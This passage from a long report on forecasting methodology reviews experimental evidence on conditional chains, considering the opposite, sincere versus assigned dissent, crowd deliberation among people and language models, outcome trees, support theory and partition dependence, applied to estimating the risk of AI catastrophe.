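The most serious mistake in a chain is to overlook what its steps have in common. Suppose that a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong, and that the forecaster does not know whether the world is fragile or robust. In a fragile world each thing has a 0.9 chance of going wrong, and in a robust one each has a 0.1 chance. She considers both worlds equally likely, so each step taken alone has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.25. But the correct answer is

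0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The chain rule still holds, but it requires the probability of the second step given the first. If the first thing has gone wrong, the world is probably fragile, which raises the probability of the second step from 0.5 to 0.82 and makes the probability of both 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The mistake grows with the length of the chain. With six such steps, multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 1.6%, but the correct figure is 27%.

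Shared causes can also work in the other direction. If an early disaster would frighten governments into acting, the later steps become less likely once the first has happened, and multiplying their separate probabilities gives a result that is too high. In either case, the forecaster has to imagine that each step has already occurred and ask what else would then probably be true, which is much harder than listing percentages.

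The same arithmetic creates a problem when a panel builds a tree together. Suppose one expert gives both steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives both 0.1. Multiplying each expert's steps gives totals of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. If the organisers instead average the experts' answers at each step and then multiply, they get 0.25. The difference comes purely from the order of the calculation, and neither figure is necessarily more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar effect in their own work, where the average updates in a group's combined tree can differ considerably from values calculated for each person first.

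Forecasters can also disagree about the shape of the tree, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which shape is more accurate. Sceptics in the 2023 project stressed how many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while one worried participant replied that avoiding extinction also required many things to go right. For example, a tree in which catastrophe requires seven harmful steps, each 50% likely, puts its probability below 1%, while a tree in which survival requires seven safeguards, each 90% likely to hold, puts the chance of survival below 50%.

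### Predictions that evidence can test

The theory predicts that discussion will help most when participants hold different evidence. To test this, researchers need to use questions with known answers and compare forecasts made after the discussion with the average of those made before it. Comparing them with individual forecasts would overstate the benefit of discussion, because moving toward the average can by itself make individual forecasts more accurate. Participants who began with different information should beat the average, and their final forecasts should sometimes fall outside the range of their initial ones. Participants who had all read the same material should do no better than the average. If they do better, argument must improve judgment in some way other than sharing facts, perhaps by exposing errors of reasoning.

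Disagreements that come from different priors should survive a thorough exchange. Opponents would each be able to state the other's case to the other's satisfaction and still barely change their forecasts. If most disagreements were instead resolved once people understood each other, they would have come mainly from differences in information or from misunderstanding, and longer discussions would be worthwhile.

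Under the formula, how much a crux narrows disagreement should depend on how much the parties disagree about the crux and how much the answer would move each of them. Researchers can record the conditional forecasts in advance and check, once the crux has resolved, whether people adopt the probabilities they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose to do this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. If people explain away unwelcome answers, the VOI and VOD calculated in advance will have overstated what the cruxes could achieve.

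An outcome tree should improve accuracy when forecasters know more about the branches than about the whole and their errors on different branches are unrelated. It should reduce the scatter among forecasters more reliably than it reduces a bias they share. When the steps in a chain have a common cause, the overall probability should come out too low unless forecasters estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. A fair test would randomly assign forecasters to answer the same questions either directly or with a tree.

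## Controlled experiments on opposing views

Most experiments on opposing views use questions whose answers researchers can check, such as historical dates or the number of disks in a jar, so scoring is quick. Some measure calibration, and others measure how far an estimate is from the truth. A few record only whether people thought of new arguments or changed their attitude, which does not show that their judgment improved.

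### Arguing against oneself

People can look for opposing arguments without an opponent. By the late 1970s, psychologists had found that people are usually overconfident about general knowledge. Typically, only about 75% of the answers people rated 90% likely to be correct were correct, and about 20% of the answers they called certain were wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people look for reasons that support their chosen answer and neglect reasons against it.

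Seventy-three volunteers answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. After ten questions they answered ten more, but this time they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each possible answer. The table shows the results for the 68 people who used the probability scale properly.

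| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Calibration error, the part of the Brier score that comes from the mismatch between stated probabilities and the share of correct answers, fell by 0.017. This was a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from choosing the right answer more often and from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but neither change was statistically significant on its own.

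In a second experiment, 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and then 30 more with a shorter exercise. One group wrote a single reason supporting each answer, another wrote a single reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Calibration error barely changed in the group that wrote supporting reasons (0.020 to 0.018). It fell from 0.015 to 0.009 in the group that wrote opposing reasons, the only statistically significant change. Koriat and colleagues concluded that the opposing reasons caused the improvement. However, the group that wrote both kinds improved by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, so the experiment is weak evidence that an opposing reason works better alone than with a supporting one. When they asked 44 more people to write a reason for each answer before choosing, calibration did not improve.

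People can also write down an opposing reason without giving it weight. In the first experiment, Koriat and colleagues found that people's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for their chosen answer, but no correlation with the strength of their reasons for the other answer. Likewise, an expert may state an opponent's case fairly and still base her probabilities on her own.

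Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, report that later researchers also had difficulty replicating the improvement, and cite attempts from 1982 and 1992. They add that people who weigh evidence fairly can still appear overconfident if researchers pick unusually tricky questions or if people's stated probabilities contain random error. Someone whose estimates vary randomly around the right value will sometimes say 95% when 80% would be correct, so more than 5% of the answers given 95% will be wrong.

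Sieck and colleagues had more success asking people to choose an answer and then judge the probability of each option as if it were the only one. This reduced both confidence and overconfidence in two experiments. They think people usually build a case only for the option that feels familiar. If so, building a case for the rival position may help more than collecting objections to one's own.

Forecasts of real events provide a harder test. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months to name the minimum result they would count as a win and the probability of achieving it. They asked a randomly chosen group to think first of reasons why they might fail. They later learned the outcome for 481 lawyers, including 212 from this group. Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups, but only about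 57% of all the lawyers achieved their goal. Lawyers who gave themselves more than a 60% chance were clearly overconfident in both groups.

The lawyers' study has weaknesses. Each lawyer made only one forecast, 18 of those asked for reasons refused to give any, and the study lost 44% of its original participants, mostly because courts postponed their trials. But the identical averages leave little sign of even a modest benefit. Lawyers routinely anticipate the other side's arguments, so the exercise may not have brought anything new to mind. The same may be true of experts who have debated AI risk for years.

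Two other papers on considering the opposite examined how people treat evidence but did not test calibration. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with about 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty assessed research on whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with whichever study contradicts them. Asking participants whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way had it found the opposite reduced this bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The method could help adversaries resist explaining away unwelcome results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found in two studies, one with experts in a real-world setting, that listing reasons why a suggested number is inappropriate weakens its influence on people's own estimates.

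People can also argue against their own estimate to produce a second one, then average the two. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. They then told 50 of the students to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too early or too late, and give a second answer. The other 51 simply answered again.

| What the student's first date was averaged with | Typical reduction in error |
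|---|---|
| The same student's plain second answer | 0.3% |
| The same student's deliberately opposed answer | 4.1% |
| Another student's answer | 7.1% |

The opposed answers were not reliably more accurate than the first ones. They helped because the two answers fell on opposite sides of the true date more often, 13.6% of the time compared with 7.9% when students simply answered again. Students still did better by asking someone else than by giving an opposed answer themselves.

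White and Antonakis reanalysed these data in 2013 and disputed the advantage over plain repetition. Students who simply answered again gave the same date in 20% of cases, so averaging could not improve those answers, while students who argued against their first answer repeated it in only 1%. Using a measure of accuracy that did not depend on the number of identical answers, White and Antonakis found no difference between the groups. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the result depends on the measure but defended their own, arguing that people really are reluctant to change an answer and that their instructions were meant to overcome this. All of these figures concern errors in dates, not the calibration of probabilities.

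### Assigned and sincere dissent

An organisation without a natural dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the designs. Each participant favoured a low award in a compensation case and learned that two other people did too. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments and used the same ones in both conditions, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed.

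*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001) compared the same three conditions. According to its abstract, which the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* reproduces, sincere dissent led to a larger share of original thoughts, more consideration of the opposing position and more change of attitude. The devil's advocate prompted people to think of further support for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) assessed the quantity and quality of participants' solutions, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter was again more effective.

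These experiments measured thoughts, attitudes and ideas, so they do not show that sincere dissent makes people more accurate. Some of the extra attitude change may be a reasonable response to the dissenter's sincerity, even if listeners thought no harder about the arguments. Sincere dissent is evidence that the arguments persuaded at least one person, while a devil's advocate's speech is not.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three tried to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member received different information, and nobody could identify the best candidate without the others' facts. When all three members began by favouring the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even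 if no member initially preferred the best candidate, and more often still if one member did.

This result is important because it separates the effect of dissent from the effect of superior knowledge. In some earlier experiments the dissenter had received all the information, so a group could do well by deferring to that person. In the 2006 experiment, two people who were wrong in different ways could help each other. The researchers attributed most of the benefit to more intense discussion and some of it to a less one-sided exchange of facts. They scored choices and did not ask for probabilities.

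### Why discussion improves some crowds and not others

Experiments on numerical estimates seem to conflict on whether people should see one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 people to answer factual questions five times in a row. Between rounds, some saw their group's average answer or all of the individual answers, while others saw neither. Those who saw other people's answers converged and became more confident, but their collective error did not fall.

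Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) obtained a more favourable result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, which studied 1,360 participants in online networks. When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate even as individual answers converged. But when one central person's answers reached everyone else, the average tended to move towards that person's answers and was more likely to become less accurate.

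Exchanging estimates can improve a group's average if the less accurate members revise more. Suppose that the true value is 100, Ann says 110 and Bob says 190, so their average is 150. If both move an equal distance after seeing the other's answer, the average stays at 150. But if Bob is unsure and moves 60% of the way towards Ann, while she moves only 10% of the way towards him, they end at 142 and 118, and their average improves to 130. If Ann is the unsure one and the percentages are reversed, the average worsens to 170. Becker and colleagues found that the more accurate participants tended to revise their answers less, as Ann does when the average improves. A central person disrupts this process because everyone moves towards that person's answer, whether or not it is a good one.

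The same process can work among people who share a political bias. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports two online experiments with factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give different answers. Participants saw answers only from members of their own party, yet both parties became more accurate and the gap between them narrowed. However, they were estimating known quantities, so some members of each party could have had a reasonable idea of the answer and held to it. A camp of AI experts who all reason from the same untested premise may have no members with a reasonable idea of the answer.

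In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas and colleagues, 2018), 5,180 members of a live audience answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions, instead of only exchanging numbers, and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites several later studies that replicated this advantage in other contexts.

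These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Lorenz and colleagues let estimates spread through a whole group without any reasons attached, so people could copy an answer but not examine the reasoning behind it. Navajas and colleagues let people explain their answers within separate groups, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others. If twenty people settle on one number, they share a single error, whereas four separate groups of five make four errors, which may partly cancel.

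Lorenz and colleagues found no gain over simply averaging people's initial answers, while the other three experiments did.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models make some of these comparisons easier, because researchers can form a group of identical members and choose questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, on subjects such as geopolitics, economics and technology. Models in groups of three first made independent forecasts. Each model then reviewed the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and gave a new forecast. The researchers compared the median of the three forecasts before and after this single round.

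Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others consisted of three copies of one of them. Schneider and Schramm also prepared three pieces of background information for each question, and either gave all three to every model or gave each model a different one. The table shows log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.693.

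| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups of copies did not improve. Brier scores followed the same pattern, falling from 0.162 to 0.153 for mixed groups with shared information. Each group was compared with its own earlier median, so the gain exceeds what aggregating the same forecasts had already achieved. Calibration did not clearly change.

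The evidence is weaker than it looks from the one low p-value. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. They also tested each kind of group separately instead of testing whether mixed groups gained more than groups of copies. A rough calculation from their published figures puts that difference at about 2.5 standard errors with shared information and about 1.1 with separate information, assuming the two kinds of group are independent. Mixed groups probably benefited more, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

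The experiment could not show whether models gain by pooling what they know. Schneider and Schramm expected the largest benefit when each model held different information, but the gain was about the same when all the models had the same information. They then found that the background information had not significantly improved the models' independent forecasts, so exchanging it could not have helped much. The improvement in the mixed groups must have come largely from something else, such as one model noticing a weakness in another's reasoning.

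The 2026 study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues allowed a longer exchange. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. Before each round of the 2026 football World Cup, the models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and the 32 knockout matches. The researchers collected 12 independent forecasts and four group forecasts for each of the 44 events. The average of the group forecasts was more accurate for 31 of them. Each group's agreed forecast also tended to beat the average of its members' opening forecasts, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

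The averaged group forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, even though the models knew nothing of the season's results or injuries. But the comparison covered only 44 events, and the market's favourites won 35 of them. Giving every favourite a 65% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.184, and raising every forecast to 75% would have improved the score to 0.165 without any better idea of which favourites would lose. The groups' improvement could therefore have come partly from greater confidence in favourites.

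Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of copies of one model on two other tasks, though not on the World Cup. In one, models estimated the number of disks in a jar from 14 photographs. For mixed groups, the average of each group's first answers had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, and discussion reduced it to 0.164. Copies of a single model did not improve significantly, whichever company's model the researchers used. The result was similar when the models judged whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper.

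The jar task also compared models that saw only the others' estimates with models that discussed them. Both groups improved on their own first answers, but the models that held discussions improved more. This supports the explanation for the contrast between the human experiments of Lorenz and Navajas, although the evidence comes from only one simple task and three small models.

Google's model by itself was more accurate than the mixed groups on the jars and the World Cup, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the conference papers. Discussion among different models was useful mainly because nobody could have known in advance which model would be best.

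### Applying the results to the year 2100

Listing opposing reasons may affect forecasts of a catastrophe differently from quiz answers. In the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, every probability was between 50% and 100% and people were overconfident on average, so anything that made them less sure tended to help. A sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance is 99% sure that it will not happen. If she lists reasons why it might, she will probably raise her estimate, whether the evidence supports 5% or 0.01%. For someone who gives it a 20% chance, the instruction to consider the opposite is ambiguous. It could mean looking for reasons to expect a catastrophe, or for reasons why the danger is smaller than she thinks. Organisers would have to ask for both kinds of reasons, and they could not tell from the direction in which forecasts moved whether they had improved.

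The benefit of pooling separate information also depends on what the group collectively knows. Each three-person group in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment had all the facts it needed to find the best candidate, but no group of experts has the facts that will decide what AI does by 2100. Discussion can still reveal that one side has missed a technical result or misunderstood an argument, and sincere opponents seem more likely than appointed ones to prompt people to look for such errors. But none of these experiments tested a long-range disagreement between people who already know the same facts.

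The improvement in Becker and colleagues' networks depended on more accurate people changing their estimates less. People may have some sense of how much they know about a familiar quantity, but experts on AI catastrophe have never learned how their long-range forecasts turned out. Even regular feedback may not be enough to improve calibration. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than less experienced lawyers. After their cases ended, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had achieved the goal they originally stated. The written predictions that adversarial collaborations require would at least expose such discrepancies.

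## Controlled experiments on outcome trees and decomposition

An outcome tree usually includes a branch for everything its author did not list. If forecasters put too little probability on that branch, they neglect possible routes to catastrophe. But adding branches can change their answers even when the branches give forecasters no new information. Psychologists have found both effects, mostly in studies of everyday topics, but have rarely checked the resulting probabilities against actual outcomes.

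### Missing branches

The classic experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), used a tree that traces a car's failure to start back to its possible causes. The tree had seven main branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Students who saw the full tree assigned an average of 7.8% of cases to "all other problems".

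Other students saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and vandalism branches. The first group had given those three a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have grown to 46.8%, but it reached only 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from about 26% to 43%. Similarly, when the researchers removed the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, students gave "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have received 61.1%.

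Fischhoff and colleagues also tested experienced garage mechanics, who gave the catch-all branch roughly half the share it should have had. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

The obvious explanation is that people forget causes the tree doesn't show, but other explanations are more charitable. A student who sees no ignition branch might count an ignition fault as a battery problem, or assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and would have listed the common causes. The experiment compared one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records, so it can't show that the full tree gave the right shares.

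Experts on AI may find it harder than mechanics do to notice a missing branch in a tree, because mechanics have years of experience with broken-down cars, while AI experts have no past AI catastrophes to consult.

### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support. The judged probability of A rather than B is

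support for A / (support for A + support for B).

Listing the parts of an event usually brings more support for it to mind, so judged probabilities can change even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about the event. Suppose a train is late, and mechanical failure has a support of 6 while all other causes together have 4. The judged probability of mechanical failure is 60%. If the question instead lists brake failure, engine failure and other mechanical failures, these might have supports of 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 8, and the probability would rise to 8/12, or 67%. If the question instead lists the alternatives, such as bad weather and staff shortages, their support might rise from 4 to 6, which would lower the probability of mechanical failure to 50%.

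Tversky and Koehler found this pattern when they asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. When students judged the parts separately, they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. The effect was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking about 100 imagined cases may therefore help, although people in the car experiment were asked this way and still neglected the missing branches.

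Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect among physicians. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to doctors at Stanford. One group estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option an average of 50%. A second group saw three more named diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's last option, but received 69% in total. In another part of the study, physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a hospital patient. Exactly one of the four had to occur, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

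The longer list may have improved the Stanford doctors' judgment. If they had overlooked appendicitis, for example, 69% may have been closer to the truth than 50%. But the Tel Aviv estimates cannot all have been right, because they added up to more than 100%. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a later survey with three diagnostic cases, in which estimates again added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger when the survey listed more diagnoses, and it appeared on all three response scales, so it does not depend on asking people for numbers.

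A model in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* shows why this matters most for rare events. It assumes that people judge a probability by imagining a limited number of cases, N, and then pull the result towards 50% because their sample is small. If their underlying belief is P and the strength of the pull is a, the average judgment is

(N × P + a) / (N + 2a).

With N at 8 and a at 1, someone who believes that an event has a 4% chance will say 13.2%. If she judges four separate parts of the event, each with a 1% chance, she will say 10.8% for each, or 43.2% in total. The excess grows by 10 points with each extra part. With 98 imagined cases instead of 8, the bias is much smaller, but the parts still add up to 7.9%, compared with 4.9% for the event as a whole. A long list of unlikely routes to disaster could therefore raise a forecaster's total substantially even if she had already considered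 all of them.

### When a list lowers the estimate

*Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing parts of an event can make it seem less likely instead of more likely when the parts listed are unusual. People asked about death from disease think of common diseases. If the question mentions a few rare ones and then "any other disease", they focus on weak examples and give a lower probability. An AI outcome tree that starts with its most exotic scenarios could likewise make the whole category seem less likely.

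A related effect occurs when people read somebody else's probabilities. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people judged a risk to be smaller when it was divided into several pathways. In one scenario, people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants saw only this total, while others also saw a list of flea species that each accounted for a small share of it, such as 8% or 10%. The second group rated infection as less likely. The researchers suggested that the small numbers made people think the outcome was unlikely.

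Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed these experiments and found that much of the difference came from a minority of participants who gave very low answers after seeing the list. Most people who saw the list answered close to the correct total. The researchers then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the pathways' probabilities instead of adding them. Among the 192 people analysed, the effect was large (1.17 standard deviations) for those who did not mention the 58% total, and there was no reliable effect for those who did. People explained their answers after giving them, so this comparison cannot prove that overlooking the total caused the low answers.

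These results do not contradict support theory, because the flea experiments gave people the probabilities, while the earlier experiments asked people to produce them. The same tree could therefore inflate its author's estimate and make the danger seem smaller to some of its readers. Stating the total clearly beside the branches should reduce the effect on readers.

### Equal shares for every branch

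People who know little about a set of possibilities often start by giving each the same probability. They then adjust for what they know, but usually not enough, so their answers depend on how many possibilities they see. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found it in five studies, including one with leading experts in decision analysis. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject.

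Partition dependence could also explain much of the car result. In the full tree, "all other problems" and the three pruned branches made up four of the seven branches, so equal shares would have given them 57%. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" was one of four branches and would have received 25%. A student who started from equal shares would have given that branch too little even if she remembered every missing cause.

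A question's wording can have the same effect without any tree. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four 2003 experiments with 603 American participants. Two versions of one question described the same event. One asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, yes or no. The other asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. The table shows the median answers to this and similar pairs.

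| Subject | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests several | Equal share of the several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one of seven possibilities | 23.75% | 15% | 14% |
| Sport, one of seven | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| A share price, one of 30 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Weather, five of seven | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job offer, one of ten candidates | 70% | 50% | 10% |

In the fourth row, the wording with more possibilities raised the answer, as the theory predicts. If that wording simply made people more cautious, it should have lowered the answer there too. Ding and Feldman found clear effects for this question and for the job offer. The effect was smaller for the first weather question, the evidence for sport was mixed, and the difference for the share price was not statistically significant. Participants answering the job question had read part of a recommendation letter about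 the candidate, so having some information does not remove the bias.

In the replication, the wording of a risky bet made no reliable difference to whether people took it. When the wording suggested two possibilities, 21% took the bet, compared with 24% when it suggested many. In the 2003 study, the figures were 23% and 11%. People may state different probabilities without becoming more willing to act on them. However, the bet resembled the share-price question, where the wording also had little effect on stated probabilities, so this is weak evidence that judgments and choices respond differently.

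A simple model shows how much the way a tree is drawn could affect a forecast. Suppose that a forecaster's evidence supports a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe. Her answer is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on that estimate and 20% on an equal split of probability among the branches.

| Branches of the tree | Equal share for catastrophe | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 | 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2% |
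| Catastrophe; four milder outcomes | 1/5 | 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe; two milder outcomes | 3/5 | 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 60% = 15.2% |

Her answer more than doubles between the second tree and the third, although both cover every possibility and her evidence is the same.

A 20% weight on equal shares would be far too high for some experts. The sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk gave catastrophe a median probability of 0.12%. A sceptic at that median who saw catastrophe as one of two possibilities could have given equal shares a weight of at most 0.24%. But even a small weight matters when the probability is low. On a two-branch tree, a weight of 0.1% would account for 0.05 percentage points, or over 40% of the sceptics' median.

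A similar problem affects chains of yes-or-no steps, where equal shares pull the estimate for each step towards 50%. In a chain of six steps, such as Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, this pulls the overall probability towards 1.6%, whether it started higher or lower. Under the same 80–20 weights, someone who believes each step is 95% likely will say 86% for each, and her overall probability falls from 74% to 40%. Someone who believes each step is 10% likely will say 18%, which makes her overall probability 34 times too large.

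One remedy is to subtract one answer from another. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models judgments as a mixture of evidence and equal shares, much like the calculation above. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of advanced AI by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2050. With the same weights as before, her answers to two yes-or-no questions will be 34% and 50%. Equal shares contribute 10 points to each answer, so subtracting one from the other removes that contribution. The difference is 16 points, a fifth smaller than the 20 points she believes. If the differences between other dates shrink in the same proportion, an analyst can rescale them all. The paper reports preliminary evidence that its method reduces partition dependence.

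Organisers could also ask the same question with several trees and average the answers. Comparing the answers would show how much they depend on the way the tree is drawn, but averaging them would not necessarily remove the bias. The three answers in the table average 11.9%, still about three times what the evidence supports.

### Evidence that decomposition helps

The best evidence for breaking a question into parts comes from estimates of quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked people to estimate unfamiliar quantities either directly or by estimating several parts and combining them. Combining parts was generally more accurate, particularly when people knew little about the answer. For example, many people who don't know how much petrol a country's cars burn in a year can make reasonable guesses about the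 number of cars, the distance each travels and the fuel it uses per kilometre.

Later work showed that the benefit of decomposition depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting the question helped on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made other estimates worse. In a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor recommends the method when the target is very uncertain and people can estimate its parts more easily, but warns that multiplying parts is risky when their errors are related.

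The probability of an AI catastrophe meets the first of MacGregor's conditions, since estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. It is less clear that it meets the second. People have seen cars and petrol stations, but the branches of an AI tree often concern institutions and machines that do not exist yet. An expert may know a lot about the price of computing power and almost nothing about whether a future system would try to deceive its operators. A tree would then help with the branch on computing power but leave most of the uncertainty in the branch on deception.

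Decomposition's success in estimating quantities may not carry over to probabilities. A direct guess about petrol can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which leaves much more room for improvement than a guess about an event with a chance near 50%. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked for probability distributions, which state how likely different values of a quantity are, and scored them against the true values. Breaking up the questions improved neither accuracy nor calibration. A better method for producing a single number may therefore not give people a better sense of their own uncertainty.

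### Language models that split up questions

Language models can answer hundreds of forecasting questions under different instructions, which makes larger tests possible. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones and uses them to search for news. Its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd on forecasting platforms. Unlike an outcome tree, the system did not assign each smaller question a probability and combine them. Its score also reflects the model's training and the averaging of several forecasts, so it does not show how much breaking up the question contributed.

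Telling language models to calculate forecasts in a more structured way has a poor record. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most made little difference. Telling models to consider how often similar events had happened helped slightly, while telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts clearly worse. Bayesian reasoning resembles an outcome tree because it requires several uncertain numbers that must fit together, in this case a starting probability and the strength of each piece of evidence. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, which may handle such calculations better.

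### Telling new information from the effect of the drawing

A new branch corrects an omission if it reminds forecasters of something they had not considered. Those forecasters should be able to say what they overlooked and why it matters, while those who had already considered it should barely change their answers. If both groups' totals rise by a similar amount, the more likely cause is how the tree is drawn.

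Organisers could test how a tree's branches affect forecasts by randomly giving forecasters different trees that cover the same possibilities. One tree might have a single branch for catastrophe, while another divides it into misuse, accidents and loss of control. If the second group gives a higher total, the organisers could show its list of dangers to the first group but leave that group's tree unchanged. A rise in the first group's total would suggest that the list had reminded people of dangers they had neglected. If the total stayed the same, the extra branches would probably explain the difference.

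The same test could be useful in an adversarial collaboration. A worried expert may divide catastrophe into many branches and survival into few, while a sceptic may do the reverse. If their probabilities move closer together after they exchange trees, part of their dispute came from how each had framed the question. Where their answers stay the same, they disagree about the evidence or how to weigh it, and another tree is unlikely to help.

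## Expert panels and tournaments with scored forecasts

Organisations that rely on expert forecasts usually obtain them through a procedure that may combine feedback, discussion, training and a rule for weighting the experts. Researchers have scored several such procedures against known answers or later events. Some were more accurate than a simple average of independent forecasts, but it is often hard to tell which part of the procedure was responsible.

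### Delphi panels

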